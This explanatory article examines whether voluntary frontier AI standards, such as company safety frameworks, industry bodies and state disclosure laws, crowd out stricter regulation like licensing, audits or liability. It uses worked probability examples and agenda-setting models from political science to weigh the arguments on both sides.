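# Whether standard-setting for frontier AI crowds out stronger regulation

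## Frontier AI standards and the stricter rules they might displace

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these companies, several governments and various standards bodies have written standards for testing such models, securing them and reporting what goes wrong. Most of these standards are voluntary, and the legally binding parts impose only light requirements. Researchers, campaigners and legislators disagree about whether the standards make stricter regulation more or less likely.

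Most legislators define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because "most capable" is too vague for legislation. As Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, but they know beforehand how much computation the training will take. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, one of three US state laws on the subject, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

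A standard is a written specification of what a developer should do, such as run a certain test or report certain incidents, whether or not any law requires it. Standards differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Who writes the standards, and with what force

AI companies set standards for themselves in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time of its count. A company can also rewrite its framework. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models on the grounds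 that competitors were "blazing ahead".

Companies also write standards together, chiefly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum describes its job as identifying best practices and supporting standards development, along with research and information-sharing. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four areas of work: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so the members are the same firms that a stricter rule would bind. Thomas points out that the Forum has no statutory authority or government oversight and that membership is voluntary. Elon Musk's company xAI was not a member when Thomas wrote in April 2026.

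Three of the members have since planned a firmer body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. The resemblance is only partial, because every US broker must join FINRA, a federal agency approves its rules, and it can bar a firm from the business. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead without it and launching in late 2026 or early 2027.

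Governments have negotiated voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. The White House obtained a first set in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In the spring of 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the White House considered requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. The order that followed in June, the most recent American scheme, only lets willing companies give the government early access to their models.

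Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), its European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, and the US government's standards institute, NIST. Companies can normally choose whether to follow these standards, but laws often refer to them, which gives them force. *Regulatory Markets*, an article on AI governance, says that almost every government that has tried to regulate AI has turned to standard-setters outside government, because AI systems are difficult to control through the text of statutes. The article also raises the objection that many of the choices involved are value judgements, which technical committees have no democratic mandate to make.

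Finally, legislatures write standards into law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law closely follows existing practice. It requires a large developer to explain how its framework incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must also publish a report on each new model, but can use a system card, the summary of a model's tests that companies were already issuing.

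All these documents have similar contents. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine of them: the Seoul commitments, a proposal by Anthropic, the European Union's code of practice and six state bills. All nine ask a developer to write and publish a safety framework, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differ more in which models and harms they cover, and most in how binding they are. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) considers voluntary company commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems.

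### The ladder of stricter options

A stricter option is a rule that binds developers more tightly than the standard under discussion. The term is relative. California's disclosure law is a stricter option beside a voluntary promise, and a light measure beside a licence. The main options run roughly from loose to tight:

| Option | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety framework and a summary of its risk tests, and report serious incidents |
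| Mandatory outside audit | Open its records to an independent auditor |
| Licensing | Get permission before it trains or sells frontier models |
| Government power to block a release | Hold back or withdraw a particular model on official orders |
| Strict liability | Pay for harm its model causes, even if it took reasonable care |
| Limits on computing power | Keep its training runs below a fixed size |
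| Pause or ban | Stop developing more capable models, for a time or for good |

An imaginary developer, Tern, has revenue of $2 billion a year and a new model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Tern's testers find that the model gives a novice real help with one step in growing a dangerous virus. They disagree about whether this crosses the risk threshold in Tern's safety framework, and a rival will launch in six weeks. If there are only voluntary standards, Tern's managers can decide either to hold the model back or to release it on the grounds that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

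A disclosure law modeled on Illinois's requires Tern to publish a summary of the virus result by launch day, though it may redact details to protect security or trade secrets. Tern must not mislead anyone about the result and must report a serious incident within 72 hours, but it may still launch. The penalties are also not large for a company of Tern's size. New York's law carries fines of up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The higher figure is 0.15 per cent of Tern's annual revenue.

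An auditor can read what Tern redacted. Under the Illinois act, the auditor can have no financial interest in Tern, and Tern cannot make the fee depend on the findings. But the auditor checks whether Tern obeyed the statute and followed its own framework, so Tern can pass even if the limits it set for itself are lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more thorough audits, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential material check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. How much such an audit would constrain Tern depends on who wrote the standards.

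Licensing gives the decision to a regulator and moves it to before the model is trained. In a version Belfield sketches, Tern would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do. If the regulator found the case unconvincing, it would refuse the license and Tern would not train the model. The idea once had support inside the industry, and OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models in 2023.

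If the government can block releases, it can also act on what the finished model turns out to do. Belfield's "release gate" would let regulators study independent test results and then demand more tests or better safeguards before Tern could launch. An overworked agency may not respond, so it matters a great deal whether Tern must wait for approval or can launch unless the agency objects.

Under strict liability, Tern can launch when it likes, but if somebody uses the model to start an outbreak, the victims can claim damages without proving that Tern was careless. Thomas doubts that this would deter much, because the damages from a catastrophe would exceed anything a company could pay, and its managers know it. For the worst risks, liability may therefore constrain Tern less than a licence would, so its place on the ladder is debatable.

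A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have ruled out Tern's model regardless of its test results. Belfield's scheme would reserve large stocks of advanced chips for developers who accept oversight, and auditors would watch data centres for undeclared training runs, but it would not set a fixed cap. Under a pause, Tern could not make a case for its model until the government lifted the pause.

### What is law in December 2026

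California's disclosure law has applied since January 2026, and New York's requires developers to register by 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report incidents. Only Illinois has made outside audits mandatory, and that requirement is not yet in operation. Illinois became the first state to adopt one when its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits are due in 2028. California and New York do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

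Stricter rules exist only in fragments. The Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) objected that nobody in the US government could forbid an unsafe release. That is still broadly true, although on 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to bar people without US citizenship from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), and a House bill covers emergency shutdowns (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), but neither is law. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act goes further than anything in US law, since it lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closest to licensing, because many services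 offered to the public need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, whose main concern is content.

No jurisdiction has a strict liability rule written for frontier AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove a defect. In the US, after California's governor vetoed the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. No country caps the size of training runs or has ordered a pause in frontier AI development.

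### The dispute

Critics claim that light standards displace strict rules. Once companies can point to a framework, a forum and a disclosure law, legislators feel that somebody is dealing with the problem, and the pressure for licences or a power to block releases fades. Some critics add that companies write standards to prevent strict rules.

Defenders claim that light standards serve as a starting point for strict rules, because a regulator cannot license or audit anyone without a written account of good practice, and making an existing practice compulsory is easier than inventing one in a statute. They also think that without the light standard there would often be no rule at all.

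Suspicion of the companies' motives is common. Three campaign groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, titled their proposals "Zero Trust" and argued against relying on technology companies to regulate themselves, as PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* reports. An article from CEPA, a think tank friendlier to self-regulation, acknowledges that developers may come to accept self-regulation as the lesser evil because it could spare them prescriptive rules or outright bans. According to The Dispatch, a California bill, SB 813, would explicitly reward developers that met the standards of a licensed private body with a shield against tort claims over harmful uses of their systems. OpenAI has endorsed the approach common to the three state laws as a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State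 AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The defenders' case rests largely on how little anyone yet knows about the technology. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late leave people exposed. They value California's law because it produces evidence for later legislation, and they say explicitly that lawmakers should not stop there. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise presents mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Belfield goes furthest, predicting that structures already in place will themselves create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding.

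Few critics object to standards themselves. *The case for mandatory pre deployment safety audits*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a standard, an independent audit against it, authority to block a release that fails, and incident reporting afterwards. It calls this the smallest package that does what voluntary governance cannot. Singer and colleagues would start with the framework and the reporting, then use the evidence to decide what comes next. Critics fear that legislators who have passed the easy half of the package will not pass the rest.

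## What it means for one policy option to crowd out another

The fear that legislators will pass the easy half of a package and then stop is a claim about what would have happened if the easy half had never existed. A standard crowds out a stricter option if it makes that option less likely, later or weaker than it would otherwise have been. The opposite effect is called crowding in.

A standard can crowd out a strict law without anyone intending it. In terms of probability, this happens when P(strict law with the standard) is smaller than P(strict law without it). Both terms refer to the same legislature in the same years, so nobody can observe both. A standard can also delay or weaken a law without changing the probability that it passes. Suppose a country would have passed a licensing law in 2028. If it passes the law in 2031 because legislators first wanted to see how a disclosure law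 worked, the law has been delayed. If it passes the law in 2028 but covers only models above 10²⁷ operations, when it would otherwise have chosen 10²⁶, the law has been weakened.

The scenario without the standard also has to include what the standard's supporters would have done with their time. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, counts the loss of that other work as a drawback of weak rules. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and thinks campaigners' time probably achieves more when spent on strong measures. But a group that already spends most of its time on strong measures loses very little of it by issuing a statement in support of a weak bill.

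### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a legislature could pass a strict law, with a stringency of 10, or a moderate one, with a stringency of 4. A voluntary standard counts as zero, to keep the sums simple. It changes the odds as follows.

| | Strict law (10) | Moderate law (4) | No law (0) | Expected stringency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the standard | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.8 |
| With the standard | 6% | 50% | 44% | 2.6 |

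Expected stringency is the sum of each law's stringency multiplied by its chance of passing. It is 1.8 (1.0 + 0.8) without the standard and 2.6 (0.6 + 2.0) with it. The standard crowds out the strict law, lowering its chance of passing by four percentage points, but raises expected stringency by almost half.

People who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree about whether this is good news, because that depends on how much good the moderate law would do. Someone who thinks only the strict law would prevent a catastrophe will ignore the middle column and see the chance of an adequate law fall from 10 to 6 per cent, but it's a clear gain if you think that making a law any stricter prevents some harm.

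The standard lowers the chance of strict law by four percentage points and raises the chance of moderate law by thirty, so it reduces expected harm if moderate law prevents more than 4/30, or about 13 per cent, of the harm that strict law would prevent. On the stringency scale, that share is 40 per cent. A critic has to believe that nearly all the benefits of regulation come from strict law. That belief is coherent for extinction risk, and Dickens comes close to it, since he thinks weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction on their own.

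The sums change again if legislators sometimes later tighten a moderate law into a strict one. If q is the chance that they do, the eventual chance of a strict law is 10% + 20% × q without the standard and 6% + 50% × q with it. The second is larger once q passes the same 13 per cent. At q = 20 per cent, the chance is 14 per cent without the standard and 16 per cent with it. So even a person who cares only about the strict law might welcome the standard, provided the tightening comes in time.

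### Effects that resemble crowding out

The most common mistake in identifying crowding out is to overlook a shared cause. Where political will is weak, legislators tend both to adopt a light standard and to fail to pass a strict law, so the standard can seem to have prevented the law when it did not. Suppose there are 100 countries, and adopting a standard has no effect on the chance of a strict law in any of them. In the 50 with weak political will, that chance is 2 per cent, and 40 of them adopt a standard. In the 50 with strong will, it is 30 per cent, and only 10 adopt one. Strict laws would then be expected in about 8 per cent of the countries with a standard and 24 per cent of those without, entirely because of the difference in political will.

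The voluntary programmes in the Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan cannot have crowded out its proposed energy tax, because the tax had already been withdrawn. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describe how the administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels early that year. The National Association of Manufacturers helped to organise an alliance of 1,400 lobbies against it. By June the proposal was full of loopholes and heading for defeat in the Senate, and the White House withdrew it. The climate plan followed in October and relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Environmentalists rightly complained that it contained no coercive measures. Lyon and Maxwell also interviewed officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, who said that the agency typically used voluntary agreements where it had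 no legal authority to do more.

Even so, the model that Lyon and Maxwell build on this history allows for some real crowding out. In it, a regulator proposes a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more the industry stands to lose. If the tax fails, the regulator offers a voluntary agreement that subsidizes firms that adopt cleaner technology. A firm that has already adopted the technology would owe no tax, but it expects to miss out on the subsidy if the tax passes, so it too has a reason to lobby against the tax. The prospect of a voluntary agreement therefore makes the tax less likely to pass, although the agreement still comes about because of political opposition. The same would hold for frontier AI only where a voluntary scheme gives companies something they would lose under a strict law.

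Writers on AI policy often assume that political will to regulate is weak. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that the race to build AI weakens the case for traditional regulation, so it proposes incentives for safety during what it calls a regulatory drought. If Congress adopted such incentives and never passed a licensing law, weak political will could explain both, and the incentives might not have crowded out the law.

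Postponement is harder to separate from crowding out, because a delay that the standard causes is crowding out when measured by timing. But some delays are deliberate, such as the one in Singer and colleagues' plan to gather evidence from disclosure first. If that plan works, the disclosure law will still be in force for some years with nothing stricter, and during those years the plan will look the same as one that has failed. The delay counts as crowding out only if the stricter law would have come sooner without the first step.

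Legal override also differs from crowding out, because a national law that voids stricter state laws does so regardless of what legislators think of the standard.

A weak rule can also lower safety directly, even if it displaces no stricter law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between two firms. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular market. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The developer then invests in safety, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue from the finished product. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

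In this example, the general developer is Tern, the imaginary company from the previous section, and the specialist sells software that summarises doctors' notes. In the simplest version of the game, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. The two firms split the revenue equally. With no regulation, Tern contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

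Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 and holds only the specialist to it. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets Tern contribute nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401, and it stays in business because its revenue of 0.245 just covers this. Tern keeps its own 0.245 and spends nothing. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal revenue split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this way, so at worst the rule removes about a quarter of the safety that the firms would have provided without it.

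Stronger rules on both firms, with a floor of 0.5 for Tern and 1.0 for the finished product, double safety to 1.0. Each firm earns 0.25, more than it earned with no regulation. Each can afford to invest because it knows the other must invest too.

This result is sometimes useful to critics of light regulation, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. The game has no legislature, so the result has no bearing on whether a weak rule makes a strict one less likely. "Weak" also has a narrow meaning here, a floor at or below the level the firms would reach anyway. Laufer and colleagues find that the rule does not backfire when it binds only the general-purpose developer, the kind of company that the California, New York and Illinois laws target. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing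 law. The backfiring result is more relevant to proposals to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models.

### The critics' argument in four premises

For standards to displace strict rules in a way that should worry anyone, four things have to be true:

1. Decision-makers treat the standard as a substitute for the stricter option.
2. They could have adopted the stricter option if the standard had not existed.
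3. The standard does not itself build support or capacity for stricter rules.
4. The displacement lasts long enough to matter.

Many supporters of standards do not see them as a substitute for regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay in favour of companies' safety frameworks, argues that voluntary commitments are unlikely to be universal or well supervised, and that the public should demand more safety than developers will volunteer. If legislators see the frameworks the same way, the crowding-out argument fails. But legislators have less time than the essay's readers, and may be content with a framework that its own defenders consider inadequate. Dickens calls this regulation fatigue and imagines the reaction: "we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?"

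The best test here is to randomise who receives information. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators or their staff about an existing standard, then ask the whole group about licensing. Random selection gives the two halves the same political leanings on average, so those leanings would not systematically bias the comparison. The weakness is that the test measures opinions, which have no consequences for the people giving them, and legislators may not vote in line with their answers.

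Of the four claims, the claim that a strict law was within reach is the most open to challenge. Dickens observes that the California and New York disclosure laws were not competing with any stronger bill. Inaraja Vera (2025) argues similarly in *Voluntary Regulation*, a paper on American environmental law, that a voluntary programme is better than no rules where the regulated industry has great power over legislators, as in farming. And if a licensing law had a 1 per cent chance of passing to begin with, a standard can lower that chance by at most one percentage point.

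Critics can point to SB 1047, a stricter bill that needed only the governor's signature. California's disclosure law cannot have caused the veto because it came afterward, just as the Clinton climate plan came after the energy tax failed. But the companies' frameworks and the White House commitments already existed and could have contributed. Political viability can also change. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Should Policymakers Consider Voluntary Regulation?* (2026), industry pressure sometimes prevents mandatory rules, and a voluntary standard may be the industry's best argument against them.

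Only records of decisions can settle this: successive drafts of a bill, lobbying files, veto messages, and interviews like those Lyon and Maxwell carried out. They can show whether a strict version was under serious discussion and whether anyone dropped it because of the standard. Officials may, however, give the more flattering account of why they accepted a weaker version.

Defenders' strongest argument is that standards build support and capacity for regulation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how safety practices that early airlines adopted through industry associations later became the foundation for binding federal rules. Wildeford expects company frameworks and government-brokered commitments to develop the same way. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* goes further and suggests that frameworks make a pause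 more likely if companies cannot put the promised protections in place quickly enough. Dickens lists more practical benefits: a standards body settles in advance who would oversee the companies, and tests of dangerous capabilities provide the measurements that a later shutdown rule would need.

Critics doubt that this is the right foundation. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power, where engineers understand how a plant can fail, and rejects the idea that ignorance about a technology justifies a lower safety standard. A regulator trained on lenient frameworks might become skilled at checking the wrong things. Inaraja Vera, who supports voluntary programmes, notes that the threat of mandatory rules can sometimes reduce enrolment in such programmes. Officials who want companies to sign up may then have a reason to avoid mentioning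 stricter rules.

Timing offers some evidence, since if a standard builds capacity, trained inspectors, draft bills and support for tougher rules should increase faster after its adoption than before. But sequence alone proves little. The aviation story is open to the same objection as the energy tax, in reverse, because more passengers and crashes could have produced both the airlines' voluntary practices and the federal rules. Dickens raises this problem about weak and strong regulation generally, and finds the research on whether small steps lead to large ones inconclusive.

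Comparing jurisdictions that adopted a standard with similar ones that did not would help, but only if the standard did not affect the second group too. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, explain why this is difficult even for pollution. What participants learn soon spreads to everyone else, so a successful programme may leave no visible difference between the two groups. The problem is worse for frontier AI because the same few companies operate almost everywhere. For example, when California requires a company to publish a safety framework, legislators in Texas can read it the same day.

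Any displacement may be temporary, because the politics of AI can change within weeks and a light scheme does not prevent a government from taking stronger measures. The export controls on Mythos and Fable came in the same month as the order on voluntary early access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. The controls were an emergency measure, far short of a licensing system, but the government was evidently still willing to act despite having a voluntary scheme.

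How much a delay matters depends on when the danger arrives. Losing three years does modest harm if catastrophic risks are twenty years away, but if they are two years away, stronger regulation could come too late. This is why people with short forecasts, such as Dickens, worry most about time spent on weak measures. Measuring how long delays last requires following jurisdictions for years after they adopt a standard. By December 2026, the longest delay anyone could have observed for frontier AI was a little over three years, counting from the first company frameworks.

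## How the proposal on the table limits what can pass

A standard can crowd out a strict law without making legislators any less worried about AI. It can change which bills reach a vote, and it can change what will happen if a bill fails, which legislators weigh when deciding how to vote. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for influence over which problems and solutions decision-makers consider. Much of the theory is decades old and comes from studies of town politics, school budgets and Congress.

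### Choosing what to argue about

Schattschneider (1960), in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, argued that political outcomes depend on which of many possible conflicts becomes dominant. The chapter illustrates this with a circle representing everyone in politics and two lines across it. The two lines split the same people into different camps, and the splits are incompatible.

A large developer and a campaigner for licensing can both support a bill requiring AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, while people who want no rules at all oppose it. The developer and the campaigner will probably oppose each other if the debate is instead about whether the developer needs permission to train its next model. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" because whoever decides which debate takes place has a large influence on who wins.

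Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz applied a similar idea to a long dispute about who ran American communities. *Two Faces of Power* (1962) recounts that sociologists kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists found that many people shared it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they faulted researchers for looking for power only where somebody made a decision. They used "nondecision-making" to mean keeping actual decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. If nobody introduces a licensing bill, researchers have no vote to study, but someone may still have exercised power.

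The absence of a bill is hard to interpret, however. Bachrach and Baratz describe what they call the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept will see them all pass, and will look powerful while having little power over Congress. In the same way, a legislator may remove licensing from an AI bill before introducing it, because licensing would lose. The bill then passes easily and leaves no record of a fight over licensing. Licensing might have lost because a standard already existed, or simply because it lacked support.

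Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision had never become a useful analytic tool, because it mixes covert control with a general bias in the political system. For frontier AI, the difference affects what evidence a researcher can find. A company's lobbyist who persuades a committee chair to drop licensing may leave emails and meeting records. But if legislators already assume that AI rules take the form of documents written by companies, nobody has to persuade them, and a researcher may find no evidence either way.

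### A take-it-or-leave-it vote

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides a way to calculate the effect of agenda control in local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the law has fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. The official knows what the voters want and asks for the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

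One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one. Each voter compares the new bridge, at its price, with keeping the old one. Voters will reject an extravagant replacement if the old bridge is in good condition, but approve one if the old bridge is nearly useless. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would be the same in both cases, provided it was worth building at all. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a plan that every voter would like to make cheaper.

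The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, though they admit this seems perverse. With a modest budget guaranteed, voters can reject an inflated one without risking having no school at all.

Oregon's school districts offered a way to test this, because they needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit. The limit was based on each district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year, so by 1978 it was about 37 times the original amount. But many districts had a very low limit, often zero, so their voters had to choose between the school board's budget and almost nothing. If the model is right, those districts should have spent more than otherwise similar districts with a high limit, whereas the limit should have made no difference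 if rival budgets could compete freely for votes. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical test when they published.

### A voluntary standard as the fallback

The same reasoning applies to AI legislation, with stringency in place of spending. Suppose possible laws range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest imaginable), and one legislator has the deciding vote. Her ideal law is a 6. She votes for a bill if it is at least as close to 6 as the fallback is.

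With no standard, the fallback is 0, six points from her ideal of 6. A strict proposer whose own ideal is 10 can offer a law of 10. That is only four points from her ideal, so she votes for it.

Now the companies adopt a voluntary standard set at 4. If the bill fails, she ends up only two points from her ideal, so she will accept only a bill between 4 and 8. The strict proposer has to settle for 8, which makes the law two points weaker than it would have been without the standard, even though nobody has changed their mind about what the law should be.

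The result is different when the proposer is lenient, with an ideal of 3. When the fallback is 0, the proposer offers a 3 and it passes. When the fallback is 4, the legislator would reject a 3, and any new law she would accept is stricter than the proposer wants, so the proposer offers no bill. The outcome rises from 3 to 4, but no law enforces it.

| Fallback | Strict proposer (ideal 10) | Lenient proposer (ideal 3) |
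|---|---|---|
| 0 | Law of 10 | Law of 3 |
| 2 | Law of 10 | Law of 3 |
| 4 | Law of 8 | No bill, standard of 4 remains |
| 5 | Law of 7 | No bill, standard of 5 remains |
| 6 | No bill, standard of 6 remains | No bill, standard of 6 remains |

As long as the fallback is below the legislator's ideal of 6, the strictest law that can pass is 12 minus the fallback, up to the maximum of 10. If the fallback is a weak standard, worth 2 or less, a law at the maximum can still pass. If the standard is worth 6, no stricter bill can pass because the legislator already has what she wants. In Romer and Rosenthal's version, too, the proposer can't gain anything once the fallback reaches the median voter's preferred level.

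These numbers depend on the legislator trusting the standard to last. If she sees a 50 per cent chance that the companies will drop it, returning the fallback to 0, she expects to end up four points from her ideal on average if her bill fails (half of 2 plus half of 6). A law of 10 is also four points away, so the strict proposer can pass it again. At a 25 per cent chance, the limit is 9. If large shortfalls worry her disproportionately, so that she squares each distance before averaging, a 37.5 per cent chance is enough for the law of 10 to pass. In all three cases, the lenient proposer can also pass a law of 3 again.

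The model therefore predicts that a standard displaces strict laws most when legislators trust it. If that is right, Anthropic made a strict law slightly easier to pass when it dropped a safety guarantee from its framework. A firmer arrangement, such as the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, would probably do more for safety than a framework that each company can rewrite alone, but for the same reason it would be a bigger obstacle to licensing.

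Crowding out does the most damage when the legislator overestimates the standard. Suppose she values it at 4, but it is worth only 2 because the companies keep so few of their promises. The lenient proposer still offers no bill, so the public gets an unenforced standard worth 2. If the legislator had known the standard's true value, she would have voted for an enforced rule worth 3. An accurate public record of whether companies follow their own standards would therefore reduce crowding out, even if it led no company to behave better.

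The legislator is happier with 8 than with 10, and in Romer and Rosenthal's referendums a decent fallback protects voters from an overreaching official. Critics who think that only the strictest law would prevent a catastrophe will still count the drop from 10 to 8 as a loss.

Frontier AI also differs from the original model in who controls the fallback. In an Oregon school district, a formula set the fallback, and the school board could not change it. AI companies write much of the fallback for a law that would bind them. If the proposer is strict, they could weaken the eventual law from 10 to 8 by raising their own standard from 2 to 4, and could avoid a law by raising it to 6.

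### How well the assumptions fit a legislature

Voters in a school budget referendum see one proposal, but in most legislatures many members can introduce bills and others can amend them. If anyone could amend freely, the bill would end up at 6 whatever the fallback was, because any other version would lose to a 6, and so a standard worth 4 would not crowd out anything. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that legislatures may offer far more room than referendums for new alternatives, coalitions and traded votes.

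Real legislatures fall somewhere between these extremes. *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking* (Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman 2013) notes that the usual models give the minority party no rights or resources, and finds important exceptions to their results when it has some. On the other hand, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* challenges the view that proposers lose most of their power once members vote strategically. That view assumes a special type of agenda that Congress often does not use. Under the full range of agendas that parliamentary practice allows, the order and form of the votes matter more, even with strategic voting.

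A committee chair who cannot prevent amendments may still be able to keep a bill from reaching the floor. Suppose the chair's ideal is 3.5. If the fallback is 0, the chair releases the bill, knowing that members will amend it to 6, because 6 is closer to 3.5 than 0 is. If the fallback is a voluntary standard of 4, the chair blocks the bill, because 4 is closer to 3.5 than 6 is. The legislature ends up with an unenforced standard of 4 instead of the law at 6 that it would otherwise have passed. This example supports the critics better than the strict proposer's loss of two points does, because the standard has displaced the law that the deciding legislator wanted.

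The assumption of a single vote fits a governor's decision quite well, since a governor can usually only sign a bill or veto it. But a legislature can try again after a veto, as in California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a lighter disclosure law in 2025. Anyone who expects a more acceptable bill next year has less reason to accept this year's, so the strict proposer might not have been able to pass a 10 even without a standard. Repeated votes can also help the proposer, however, and Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) analyses how a proposer can exploit a sequence of elections.

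A single scale of stringency also ignores the differences in kind between disclosure, licensing and liability. A legislator may like one and distrust another for reasons unrelated to how strict they are. The scale leaves out enforcement too. In the model, legislators have no reason to pass a law with a stringency of 4 if it copies a voluntary standard of 4, because it would change nothing. Yet Illinois legislators wrote a good deal of existing company practice into law, which suggests that they saw value in making it compulsory. If legislators discount a standard because nobody enforces it, the fallback is lower than the standard's stated stringency, and the standard crowds out less regulation.

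The most consequential assumption is that preferences stay fixed. The strictest law that can pass is twice the legislator's ideal minus the fallback, so a one-point change in her ideal moves the limit twice as far as a one-point change in the fallback. With her ideal at 6 and the fallback at 4, the limit is 8. If experience with the standard persuades her that tougher rules are practical, and her ideal rises to 7, the limit returns to 10. If the standard reassures her instead, and her ideal falls to 5, the limit drops to 6. What people learn from a standard could therefore easily outweigh its effect as a fallback, and the model cannot be used to predict what they will learn.

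The Oregon test relied on school districts having different fallbacks. It would not work for frontier AI because the big AI companies' frameworks are part of the fallback in every jurisdiction.

### Ready-made solutions and policy windows

The Romer–Rosenthal model begins with a proposer who already has a finished bill. In the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon studied where such proposals come from and why governments take up some and ignore others. Signé (2026) writes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that policymakers face far more problems than they have the attention or resources to deal with, and that some proposals that reach the agenda never become law.

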